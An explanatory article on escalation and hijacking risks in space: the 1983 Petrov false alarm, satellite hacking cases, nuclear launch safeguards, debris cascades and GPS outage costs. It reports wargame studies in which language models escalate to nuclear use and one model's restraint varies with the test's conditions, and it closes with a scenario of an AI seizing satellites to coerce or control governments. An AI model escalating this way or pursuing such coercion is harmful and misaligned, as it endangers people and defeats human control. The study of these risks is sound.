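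Either side can also stop the spiral alone. A state that always answers with half of what it received keeps the exchange from growing as long as its rival answers with no more than double. But neither side knows how strongly the other will respond, and engineers who trained a system by trial and error may not know how strongly their own will. SpaceX and other satellite operators avoid a milder form of this problem by agreeing beforehand which satellite will move to avoid a collision. Rival armed forces have announced no comparable agreement for their weapons.

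### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the system's command centre south of Moscow. The system then signalled four more launches and rated the warnings as having the highest reliability. Tension was already high because three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

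Petrov reported the alarm as false. He later said he expected a real American attack to open with hundreds of missiles, so a warning of five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing. He put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. Investigators later concluded that the satellites' software had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile plumes.

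An automated system's response would have depended on its rule. If the rule had been to trust any satellite warning of the highest reliability, the system would have declared an attack. The warning software did in effect make that mistake, and Petrov corrected it. If the rule had required a second kind of sensor to agree, the system would have waited for the radars and found nothing. A decision about retaliation can wait for radar because an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. But a boost-phase defence has to fire before distant radars can see the missile, so an automatic one would have fired at sunlight.

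A more sophisticated program would estimate the probability that the alarm was real. Let *A* be the chance of an American attack on a given day, *F* the chance of a false alarm like this one, and *s* the chance that a real attack would begin with only five missiles. Then

chance that the alarm is real = A × s ÷ (A × s + F)

With *s* set at 1 in 20, the answer depends almost entirely on the other two guesses:

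| Chance of an attack that day | Chance of such a false alarm that day | Chance that the alarm is real |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 83% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the last row shows the main danger. Engineers who had never seen sunlight cause this error might have judged it almost impossible, and the program would then have reported a probable attack. Petrov had an advantage over such a program because he was generally suspicious of a new machine. A designer can build in some of that suspicion by limiting the weight given to any single sensor, though warnings of real attacks would then be slower.

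The case also has limits as a warning. Petrov controlled no missiles, and a mistaken report from him would still have passed through the general staff to the Soviet leader, while the radars still showed no attack. Software might have done better than a frightened officer, and another officer on that shift might have confirmed the attack. The Soviet Union was then developing Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if its leaders were dead. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Perimeter's designers considered making it fully automatic but kept a few officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

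### Fear of losing the satellites first

A government may attack because it expects to be attacked. Suppose that striking the other side's satellites first would cost it *F* in retaliation and lost satellites, and that being struck first would cost it *S*. If it believes the other side will strike with probability *p*, attacking first looks cheaper when

p > F ÷ S

If *F* is 30 and *S* is 100, the government attacks once it thinks an enemy strike is more than 30 per cent likely. Weapons that can disable the enemy's satellites before the enemy can respond reduce *F*. If *F* falls to 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side a further reason to expect an attack.

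Orbital interceptors add to this fear because they threaten satellites as well as missiles. One of Reuters' sources called the Chinese weapon a "system of many targets". China and Russia presumably see American interceptors the same way. In February 2026, Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, who leads the Space Force's combat command, said "You can't run away from a bully forever" to argue that protecting satellites would not be enough.

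This route to war depends on the belief that a first strike would work, which is less plausible against a large group of satellites. ICEYE, for example, has about 80, and a shadowing craft can sit beside only one at a time. Moving to a satellite in another orbital plane usually takes a lot of fuel. An attacker would need either a very large fleet or a weapon that damages many satellites at once. Western officials accuse Russia of developing a nuclear weapon of that kind, and German media reported in November 2026 that Russia was preparing to put one into orbit. Russia has not commented, according to The Straits Times. Fear of a first strike is more justified for small groups of large satellites, such as those that warn of missile launches.

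Delegating retaliation to software could make war less likely or more likely. An enemy has less to gain from striking first if it knows that satellites will counter-attack even when it cuts all their links to the ground. But a satellite with such orders might mistake an ordinary radio failure for the start of a war.

### Language models as leaders

Researchers have also tested how AI systems make a country's decisions in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of the same language model each in charge of an invented country. On each of 14 turns, every copy chose from 27 actions, from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models from three starting points: a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

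All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and several built up their arms even from the quiet start. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In one run, its output justified a nuclear attack on the grounds that it had the weapons and should use them. The escalation score gave a nuclear action 60 points and posturing 4, so a few extreme moves could make up most of a run's total. These models are now several generations old, and the study is mainly useful as the first careful version of the test.

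*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparter et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts, which Rivera's team had not done. Teams made up of 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models played the teams in the same crisis. Models and experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also hardly changed their decisions when the researchers described the players as pacifists, which suggests that telling a model it is cautious may not be enough to make it act cautiously.

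Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear-armed state against another model or a copy of itself, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action. It could bluff by announcing one thing and doing another. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to simulate accidents.

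In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered or accepted its opponent's main demands, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. When it knew the game would end at a fixed turn, it escalated sharply near the end and won three quarters of its games. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it was cautious.

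The use of nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games does not predict how often real AI systems would use them. Payne did not have humans play the same game, so nobody knows how many people would also have used the weapons when they were a scoring option and no one could die. The models may also have been writing the kind of drama usually found in stories about nuclear crises. GPT-5.2's reversal is still good evidence that a model's restraint depends on the conditions of a test. Military advisers who use such models would need to test them under the deadlines of a real crisis.

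### How the same technology could calm a crisis

Better sensing would weaken several of these routes. In February 2009 a dead Russian military satellite, Kosmos-2251, destroyed a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33. Both governments could easily treat the collision as an accident because the Russian satellite could no longer manoeuvre and its path was on record. Close inspection can reassure as well as frighten, and the public learned more about Shiyan-33 from Vantor's pictures than from Beijing. After the October encounter, ICEYE's co-founder Rafał Modrzewski called for better European tracking. A company that first learns from the news that another satellite has approached its own has had no chance to ask whose it is or to move away.

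Satellites that can move by themselves are also harder to destroy in a surprise attack. A small change of speed along the orbit shifts a satellite's position by about

3 × (change of speed) × (time taken by one orbit)

on every circuit. At X36's altitude, a change of just 0.1 metres per second moves it 1.7 km per orbit, or about 26 km in a day. An attacker who has timed a high-speed crossing would have to find the satellite again. One such change every day for a year would use some 37 metres per second, which is a lot for a small satellite and affordable for a large one. It would do less against a craft like Kosmos-2612, which was already alongside and could follow with an equally small burn. Michael Traut, the head of Germany's Space Command, pointed to the cost of being chased in this way: each adjustment uses fuel and shortens the satellite's life.

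It is less clear that missile defence calms a crisis. A leader who trusts the defence to stop a few missiles can wait and check whether a warning is real, which would have helped in 1983. But the other side may worry that the shield makes it safer for that leader to attack. Trevithick notes that critics have long raised this worry about interceptors in orbit. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival's shield can stop 15. If the country fires first, 85 get through. If it waits, and an attack leaves it with 20, only 5 get through. The shield stops 15 per cent of the missiles if the country fires first and 75 per cent if it waits. That gives the country a reason to keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, which leaves less time for anyone to question the warning.

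## Who could take control without permission, and how hard is it?

A government can start a war with satellites and missiles it lawfully controls. Anyone else has to gain control of them first, and few outsiders seem to have come close. Hackers attack space companies every day, but no intruder is publicly confirmed to have steered someone else's working satellite, or fired another country's missile, by breaking into a computer.

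### What "hacking a satellite" can mean

News reports use "taking control" of a satellite to describe four very different things. The easiest is disrupting its service, for example by jamming its signal or disabling customers' equipment, while the owner can still control the satellite. Another is breaking into the ground segment, meaning the operator's computers. Many such break-ins reach only the office network, used for email and invoices, which a careful operator keeps separate from the control centre.

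Sending valid commands is harder, because the intruder's orders have to pass the satellite's checks and reach it while it is in view. Launching or redirecting a weapon is harder still, because it requires access to a separate chain of people and equipment.

Nearly every recorded attack is a disruption or a break-in on the ground. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations that year. According to the trade publication IT Brew, they hit at least 183 organisations in 46 countries, and all the operations struck ground systems or office computers, not satellites in orbit. In one case, criminals locked the South African Weather Service's computers, which cut it off from its satellite weather stations.

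Clémence Poirier, a cybersecurity researcher at ETH Zurich, searched hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Her method finds attackers who boast, but not spies who keep quiet. Companies often record incidents as mere anomalies, and governments classify the military ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground*. Attacks also follow wars. Bernstein (2026) reported in *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* that they became more frequent and more sophisticated after the American and Israeli operations in Iran.

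The table sets out the best-known cases, including one that probably never happened and one that the satellite's owners invited.

| Case | What outsiders reached | What they did not reach | Recovery |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| ROSAT, 1998 | A NASA network in the United States | The German control centre | The telescope never recovered, almost certainly from an unrelated fault |
| Landsat 7, 2007–08 | The command system, with two spells of interference | Full ability to command, at least in 2008 | None needed |
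| Terra, 2008 | Every step needed to command it, twice | They sent no commands | None needed |
| Viasat, 2022 | The ground management network and tens of thousands of modems | The satellite | Days for the network, over two months for some customers |
| Moonlighter, 2023 | The camera, by invitation | The orbit, because the craft had no engine | None needed |

### An attack on modems

The most damaging of these attacks came through the ground network that managed home internet service from KA-SAT, a satellite covering Europe. Intruders got into the network on 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, and sent genuine management commands to customers' modems. The commands overwrote part of their memory, and the modems could no longer connect. Viasat, the American company that owns the satellite, reported in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the attack affected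 several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere. It found no sign that the intruders had reached the satellite or the ground equipment that supports it.

Engineers largely stabilised the network within hours, but fixing the modems took much longer. Viasat could repair some over the air. For many others it was quicker to post a replacement, and the company shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The operator of 5,800 German wind turbines also lost the ability to monitor and control them remotely, though the turbines kept turning. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks.

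Viasat had bought the satellite the year before, but a subsidiary of the previous owner's group still ran the ground network. The attack did not affect the government customers whom Viasat served directly. But some Ukrainian military and government users relied on the same consumer modems as home internet customers, so the attack reached them too.

### Landsat 7 and Terra

The closest that outsiders are publicly known to have come to commanding a government satellite involved Landsat 7 and Terra, two American satellites that photograph the Earth for science. According to the 2011 annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Landsat 7 experienced at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008. Terra experienced at least two minutes in June 2008 and at least nine that October. The commission wrote that the responsible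 party completed every step required to command Terra both times but issued no commands. The July 2008 attempt on Landsat 7 did not get that far.

The commission's account rests on a US Air Force briefing, and the commission admitted it had no specific evidence of who was responsible. It included the events in a report on China because they resembled tactics in Chinese military writings. In *Hacked Satellites?* (2011), the physicist Laura Grego called this an extremely poor case and asked why China would hack a satellite whose pictures were already freely available. NASA had confirmed only "suspicious events" affecting Terra, with no commands sent, no data taken and no damage. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told reporters he could not attribute the incidents to anyone.

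Her criticism of the claim about China is convincing. Her suggestion that there may have been no hacking is harder to judge. A glitch would not normally complete every step needed to command a satellite, and an intruder practising for a more valuable target might prefer a science satellite that nobody guards closely. But the public has only the commission's one-sentence description of what happened. The first Landsat event is worrying whatever caused it, because nobody noticed it until the second one, nine months later.

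Grego doubted that the same approach would work on military satellites, which the government presumably does not run through commercial ground stations or connect to the internet. But armed forces also buy pictures and communications from companies that do both with their satellites.

### The telescope that turned towards the Sun

In September 1998, the view of ROSAT, a German X-ray telescope in orbit, swept across the Sun as it turned, and the light ruined part of its last working camera. A 1999 report by a NASA investigator raised the possibility that hackers were responsible, because someone had broken into a network at NASA's Goddard centre in 1998. People still cite the case as the first hacked satellite.

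The ROSAT satellite was almost certainly not hacked. Jonathan's Space Report (2011), Jonathan McDowell's newsletter on spaceflight, reported that Goddard held only copies of ROSAT's scientific data and that controllers in Germany sent all the commands. The satellite's flywheels had been unable to keep up with the turn, a plausible fault in an eight-year-old craft, and in 1991 a different failure had pointed it at the Sun and destroyed another camera. Senior scientists from the mission told McDowell that the hacking story was ludicrous. They had an interest in defending their own network, but McDowell's point that the commands came from Germany does not depend on their word.

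### A satellite that invited hackers

In August 2023, hackers took control of functions on a satellite in orbit, with its owners' permission. They were competing in Hack-A-Sat, a contest the US Air Force and Space Force had sponsored since 2020. Earlier contests used simulators and satellites on the ground, but the fourth used Moonlighter, an orbiting satellite about the size of a toaster. More than 700 teams entered the qualifying round, and the best five met in Las Vegas for two challenges on the ground and seven in orbit.

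Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) reports that the tasks included making the Moonlighter satellite photograph a place of the team's choosing and send the picture down, and getting round software that stopped it photographing certain places. The winning team, mHACKeroni, received $50,000.

The contest showed that skilled outsiders can learn a satellite's software quickly enough to misuse it. It gives little indication of how long they would need to break into a defended satellite, because Moonlighter's builders designed it to be hacked. The satellite also had no propulsion, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Hack-A-Sat's Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit*, so nobody could have moved it into another satellite's path.

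### Why old and commercial satellites are weaker

Some satellites do little to verify who is sending them commands. A senior European intelligence official told the Kyiv Post that many European satellites receive unencrypted commands because they launched years ago without the computers needed for encryption. Michael Traut of Germany's Space Command says that two Russian satellites called Luch, which have lingered close to European communications satellites, have probably intercepted their command links.

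RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) treats interception alone as no great threat, but suggests that Russia may also be warning Europe that its satellites are vulnerable. European officials worry more that someone could later use the recordings to imitate a satellite's controllers, though no public evidence shows that anyone has tried. Modern military links are designed to prevent such imitation. Encryption hides each command, authentication proves who sent it, and a running count lets the satellite reject old messages.

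The problem is hard to fix because a communications satellite may work for 15 years or more, and nobody can visit it to install a faster computer. Operators can often send up new software, but it has to run on the original hardware.

Commercial operators also have less reason to spend money on protection, since their customers pay for pictures or internet access and rarely ask who can send commands. Many rent antennas from specialist companies. One of these, Kongsberg Satellite Services of Norway, already served more than 60 satellites for governments and private firms in 2011, according to Grego. Sharing antennas saves money, but a break-in at one supplier could affect many customers. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) reports ransomware attacks on 25 space organisations in 2024.

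New commercial fleets are not necessarily vulnerable. SpaceX frequently updates the software on its Starlink satellites, which the owner of a 15-year-old satellite cannot do. But thousands of similar satellites can share the same flaw. On 24 July 2025, a failure in SpaceX's internal software, not an attack, cut off Starlink users worldwide for about two and a half hours.

The United States requires approved encryption on the command links of its national security satellites, and military crews operate most of them from dedicated sites. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested since 2012. Two testers took full control of one system in a day. The auditors did not name the systems, so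 the finding cannot be applied directly to satellites, but it suggests that military equipment is often less secure than its owners believe.

### What AI changes

AI could help an attacker most by supplying the expertise that attacking satellites used to require. Pultarova (2026) reported in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, a Space.com article from March, that researchers at CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity centre, thought an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit in as little as two years. Kristjan Keskküla, who runs the centre's space exercises, feared that hackers would hijack satellites and make them collide. He was most concerned about AI agents that can find and exploit new flaws without waiting for a person.

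Poirier told the same reporter that she knew of no AI-enabled attack on a space system, and no later case appears to be public. But she pointed to a 2024 disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft that Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, had used language models to research satellite communications and radar. Such research might precede an attack. She also said that AI had greatly shortened the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw.

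Andrzej Olchawa, a space security engineer at VisionSpace, said that understanding a spacecraft's messages used to require studying thousands of pages of documents. He said a language model can now do much of that reading for someone with no background in the industry.

This removes some of the obstacles to a hijacking, but an attacker still has to get past the satellite's checks. A modern command link may use a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so even a very capable program could not find it by guessing. It would need a flaw in the surrounding software, a stolen credential or access to a control centre that already holds the key. The Estonian warning is most plausible for old satellites that accept unencrypted commands, where an attacker needs no key. Pultarova reports no calculation behind the two years, which is best read as an expert guess.

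In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to widen the gap between organisations that keep up with new threats and the many that do not. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That forecast now looks too cautious, since AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026. In *DoD Must Embrace Autonomous On-Orbit Cyber Defense, DoD CIO Official Says*, Waterman quotes an official from the Pentagon's information office as saying that adversaries already use machine learning to find unknown software flaws. The official wanted satellites to defend themselves against intruders without waiting for instructions from the ground.

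Defenders have the same tools. Engineers now use Argo, an AI-assisted product from the company Atalanta, to prove the resilience of the Viasat network that hackers attacked in 2022, according to Associated Press' *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026). Finding a flaw helps only if someone can repair it, which is usually possible in a ground network but sometimes impossible on a satellite.

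### People who already have access

An insider can use equipment that an outsider would have to break in to use. In April 1986 John MacDougall, who worked at a satellite transmission station in Florida, used his employer's antenna to overpower the signal of the American television channel HBO. For about four and a half minutes, he replaced its programming with a message protesting against its prices. He did not control the satellite itself. A court fined him $5,000.

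Control centre staff could do more, because the satellite cannot distinguish a malicious order from a routine one. An operator can require a second person to approve any engine burn, or have software reject commands that would empty the fuel tanks. Colleagues would also see the satellite's readings change and could try to reverse the damage. These precautions would do little to stop a company's owners, who can change the rules, as Elon Musk's reported decisions about Starlink in Ukraine suggest.

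### Why nuclear missiles are harder to seize

A satellite must accept radio commands throughout its life to be useful. But a nuclear missile sits idle for decades, so its designers can make it reject almost every command. The table compares typical protections, which vary between countries and operators.

| | Older commercial satellite | Military satellite | Nuclear missile |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
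| Where control sits | Company networks and rented antennas | Mostly dedicated military sites | Guarded bases and submarines |
| Check on an order | Sometimes only its format | Encryption and authentication | Authentication codes and at least two people, often with a coded lock |
| Repairing a flaw | Software only, if at all | Mostly software | Engineers can replace the part |

The first barrier is physical custody of the weapons. Guards surround silos and storage bunkers, and submarines at sea are hard to find. American rules forbid anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. Two officers staff each underground launch centre, and two centres normally have to send the command before a land-based missile will fire.

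Coded locks add another barrier. The United States began fitting them to nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s so that allied troops or thieves could not use a weapon without a code from higher command. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Launch orders travel over military channels that do not depend on the public internet, and crews check them against sealed codes.

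Requiring several people to launch a missile helps most when they decide independently. If one officer in 1,000 were willing to join an unlawful launch, both officers in a randomly chosen pair would be willing about once in a million pairings, and all four officers in two such pairs about once in a trillion. But a forged order that looked genuine could deceive all four at once, so requiring several people protects much less against a false order than against disloyal officers.

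### What has gone wrong with missiles

Mistakes, rather than intruders, caused most of the known failures of nuclear custody. In August 2007, American airmen loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking the missiles carried dummy warheads, and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours. In October 2010, a badly fitted circuit card cut a Wyoming launch centre off from 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes.

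Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2017 that a review after the Wyoming failure found that hackers might have been able to disable such missiles. He also wrote that the Navy changed how submarine crews confirm launch orders after a discovery in the 1990s that outsiders might have got into a naval transmitter used to send them. His best-known claim is that the Air Force once set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would not be delayed. The Air Force has denied this.

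British submarine crews need no code from outside the boat to fire their missiles, so the safeguard is that several officers have to cooperate. Commanders can also prevent a launch by refusing to obey. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters, including the defence minister, who had his own nuclear briefcase, cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off from his nuclear communications. The heads of the air force, navy and missile forces reportedly agreed to ignore any launch order the plotters gave.

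Crews of conventional missiles face fewer barriers to launching, and they have fired by accident. In March 2022 an Indian unit launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and the Indian air force dismissed three officers for breaking procedure. The best-known report of hackers commanding a missile unit is doubtful. In 2015 a German magazine reported that a German Patriot battery in Turkey had carried out unexplained orders, but Germany's defence ministry said it had no evidence of this.

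Armed groups have had far more success seizing missiles on the ground. After the Houthi movement captured Yemen's capital in 2014, it took over much of the army's missile stock, along with soldiers who knew how to use it. In June 2015 the Houthis and their allies in the army fired a Scud ballistic missile at Saudi Arabia.

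## How much harm could hijacked satellites do?

Someone who seized many ordinary satellites could interrupt services that millions of people use and leave some orbits full of debris for years. The attacker could do little direct damage on the ground and would probably lose the satellites before gaining lasting power from them. Interceptors in orbit would be far more valuable to seize, if governments deploy thousands of them.

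### Why a satellite makes a poor bomb

A 500 kg satellite at an altitude of 500 km has a kinetic energy of ½ × 500 × 7,620², or about 14.5 billion joules, roughly equal to 3.5 tonnes of TNT. Almost none of that energy would reach the ground, because air resistance turns most of it into heat high in the atmosphere, where the satellite breaks up and its lighter parts burn. The surviving pieces slow down until they fall like objects dropped from a great height. A dense 50 kg piece landing at 100 metres per second carries 250,000 joules, about as much as a car at 65 km/h, and could kill a person or go through a roof. Warheads keep more of their speed because they are dense and pointed and have heat shields.

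A hijacker would also struggle to choose where the pieces fell. Dropping steeply out of a 500 km orbit takes a change in speed of about 130 m/s, more than a shoebox-sized satellite can normally manage. Many larger satellites have enough propellant, but those with ion thrusters would spiral down over weeks while military radars tracked them. Atmospheric drag then determines where they come down, and a ten-minute error in re-entry time moves the landing point by about 4,500 km. Craft with strong conventional engines can aim better. Operators steer cargo ships from the Space Station into the South Pacific, but they need an empty stretch of ocean because the debris spreads so widely.

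A satellite's contents can be more dangerous than its speed. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada. Unlike commercial satellites, it carried a nuclear reactor, and it scattered radioactive debris along a strip hundreds of kilometres long.

### Crashing into other satellites

A satellite is much more dangerous to other satellites. Two objects in randomly oriented circular orbits meet, on average, at four thirds of their orbital speed, or about 10 km per second at an altitude of 550 km (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, *An Orbital House of Cards*, 2025). At that speed a 1 kg fragment carries 50 million joules. Engineers usually assume an impact shatters a satellite completely if it delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. The fragment would deliver 87 joules per gram to a 575 kg Starlink satellite.

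Hitting a particular satellite is difficult, because a target ten metres across passes in a thousandth of a second and public orbital data are too imprecise to aim by. The target's operator would also usually get a warning and move it. Kristjan Keskküla, the Estonian specialist quoted in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, said that affecting one satellite's actions would be enough to cause problems. It could indeed cause problems, because when a Starlink satellite dodges something, it moves closer to its neighbours, which may then have to move too. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) found that one outside object could set off up to 41 further manoeuvres inside the fleet. These manoeuvres use fuel and reduce precision, but they don't destroy satellites.

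A hijacker who controlled a whole fleet would not need to aim. Thiele and colleagues calculate a "CRASH Clock", the average time before a possible collision if every satellite in low orbit stopped manoeuvring and lost control of the way it faced. It stood at 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. If the clock reads *τ* days, then

chance of a possible collision within *t* days = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

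At the May 2026 value, the chance of a collision is about 4 per cent for an interruption of two and a half hours, 33 per cent for a day and 94 per cent for a week. Starlink satellites account for most of the risk, so taking over that fleet alone would be nearly as bad as taking over everything. However, the clock counts any pass within 10 metres as a possible collision. If only passes within 4.8 metres count, the June 2025 value rises from 5.5 days to 23. An operator who regained control within hours would probably avoid a collision.

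### A cascade that takes decades

Most fears about orbital collisions concern what follows the first one. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described how fragments from one collision could cause others, until debris multiplied faster than the atmosphere could remove it. A simplified version of this Kessler syndrome fits in one line:

change in fragments per year = (g × S − d) × N

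Here *N* is the number of fragments and *S* the number of intact satellites and rocket stages. The factor *g* combines how often a fragment hits an intact object with how many new fragments each hit makes, and *d* is the share of fragments that air resistance removes each year. Once *S* exceeds *d* ÷ *g*, the number of fragments grows by itself.

Air thins quickly with height, so the threshold for runaway debris growth falls steeply. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, puts it at about 40,000 satellites at 700 km, for craft the size of Amazon's, and less than one at 1,800 km. He tested 16 constellations, mostly planned ones, each as if it were alone in an empty orbit. Six may exceed the threshold, and three more would raise the debris to a higher but stable level. One planned fleet of 10 kg satellites passed only when it could manoeuvre, which gives some idea of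 the damage a hijacker could do by permanently disabling thrusters.

Lewis defines runaway growth as unlimited growth over infinite time, so a fleet can be over the threshold for many years before collisions become common. Thiele and colleagues say a cascade takes decades to centuries to develop. Experts disagree about whether one has already begun, according to *Chain Reactions in Space* (2025). *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) reports that a cascade can also start by chance below the usual threshold, so keeping a fleet under it reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

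The 2009 collision of Iridium 33 and Kosmos-2251 did not set off a chain reaction. In March 2026 a Starlink satellite broke into hundreds of trackable pieces at 560 km. It was the fleet's second break-up in four months, according to FODNews' *TIME Investigation*, but the network kept working. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, after which shipping continued in a damaged environment. GPS satellites fly about 20,000 km up, far above the debris from a collision in low orbit, although AccuWeather's *'Crash Clock' warns Earth orbit is nearing disaster* suggests that such a collision could disrupt GPS.

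Altitude matters more than the number of satellites a hijacker controls. Most fragments from a collision at 550 km fall out of orbit within years, but at 1,200 km, where OneWeb keeps its roughly 640 satellites, they can stay up for centuries. A few deliberate collisions there would therefore do more lasting harm than many lower down. Governments with anti-satellite missiles could already do this kind of harm without hijacking anything. India destroyed a 740 kg satellite in 2019 at only 283 km to limit the debris, and 57 tracked pieces were still in orbit more than four months later, according to *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (2021).

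### Losing navigation and timing

The most widely quoted estimate of what losing satellite services would cost is $1 billion a day for an American GPS outage. It comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The figure is an average over a 30-day outage, a length the Department of Commerce chose, and it assumes that the Russian, European and Chinese navigation systems fail as well. The total is $30.3 billion, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion, and farmers would lose another $15 billion if the outage came at planting time. O'Connor and colleagues call the estimate a rough order of magnitude and likely too low, because they left out most industries that use GPS without needing its full precision.

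The UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) estimates that a seven-day loss of all satellite navigation would cost Britain £7.6 billion.

| | Britain, 7 days | United States, 30 days | Main fallback |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | :--- |
| Emergency services | £3.5bn | no separate figure | More staff, paper maps |
| Road transport | £1.7bn | $4.1bn (commercial fleets) | Maps and local knowledge |
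| Ships and ports | £1.5bn | $10.4bn | Radar at sea, nothing for automatic cranes |
| Mobile networks | none | $9.8bn | Local clocks |
| Aviation | £0.004bn | not covered | Onboard gyroscopes, ground beacons |
| Finance | none | negligible | Atomic clocks |
| **All sectors** | **£7.6bn** | **$30.3bn** | |

The British loss is about 18 per cent of the country's weekly output. The American loss is under 2 per cent of a month's output, which the RNT Foundation, a group that campaigns for GPS backups, finds implausibly low. Part of the gap arises because nearly half of the British figure covers emergency services, including slower responses, which a measure of national output would mostly miss. *GNSS The Hidden Load Bearer* (Parolini, 2026) quotes a newer estimate that puts the American loss at $58.2 billion over 30 days, or nearly $2 billion a day. The true cost could well be several billion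 a day.

The backups last for very different lengths of time. Automatic port cranes stop at once. Mobile base stations must be synchronised to within a few millionths of a second, and without GPS they rely on their own clocks. A good rubidium clock stays accurate enough for about three days and a caesium clock for months, but many stations have cheaper clocks. This explains much of the difference between the two studies, since British networks keep working through a week without GPS while American ones deteriorate over a month. The RNT Foundation's *The impact of a long lasting, widespread GPS outage* (2021) reproduces a NIST assessment that the effect of a long outage on mobile networks "would likely be staggering".

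Losing GPS would harm stock exchanges less than people often assume. American rules allow their clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, and NIST says its time signals can provide that accuracy without GPS. An exchange whose clocks drift can keep trading, although regulators can no longer prove which order came first.

Hijacking commercial satellites would cause hardly any of these losses, because the US Space Force operates GPS and most commercial satellites transmit on other frequencies. New Kerala (2026) reports testimony to Congress that GPS has not had a system-wide outage since it became fully operational in 1995. Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, but few people noticed because most receivers could use GPS instead.

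### Losing communications and pictures

Communications satellites are easier to reach, but most of the world's data travels through cables. People on ships, in aircraft, in remote areas and on islands with one cable or none have the fewest alternatives. In May 1998 the American satellite Galaxy IV failed, which cut off service to most pagers in the United States, including those of many doctors. Companies restored most service within days by moving customers to other satellites. Recovery would take longer if someone disabled many satellites at once, because there would be less spare capacity.

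Hijacked camera satellites would be of limited use, because companies already sell pictures that show details about 30 cm across, enough to recognise a type of vehicle but not a face. A hijacker would avoid paying for pictures, see ones the company had not released and learn what other customers were watching. Altered pictures could do more harm, especially if a government received them during a crisis and had no other source to compare them with.

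### What an AI could gain from satellites alone

People who worry about an AI takeover have worked through a scenario that isolates how useful satellites would be. In it, a superintelligent AI, or a small group directing one, gains control of several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. It cannot break into hardened military systems, has no robots, factories or human agents, and can do only simple tasks on the internet, such as sending messages or buying shares.

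The scenario ranks what the AI might achieve on a ladder:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Disruption | Temporary chaos or loss of service | A communications blackout |
| Coercion | Lasting leverage to force particular actions | Blackmail or repeated outages |
| Control | A durable ability to dictate policy | Governing a territory |

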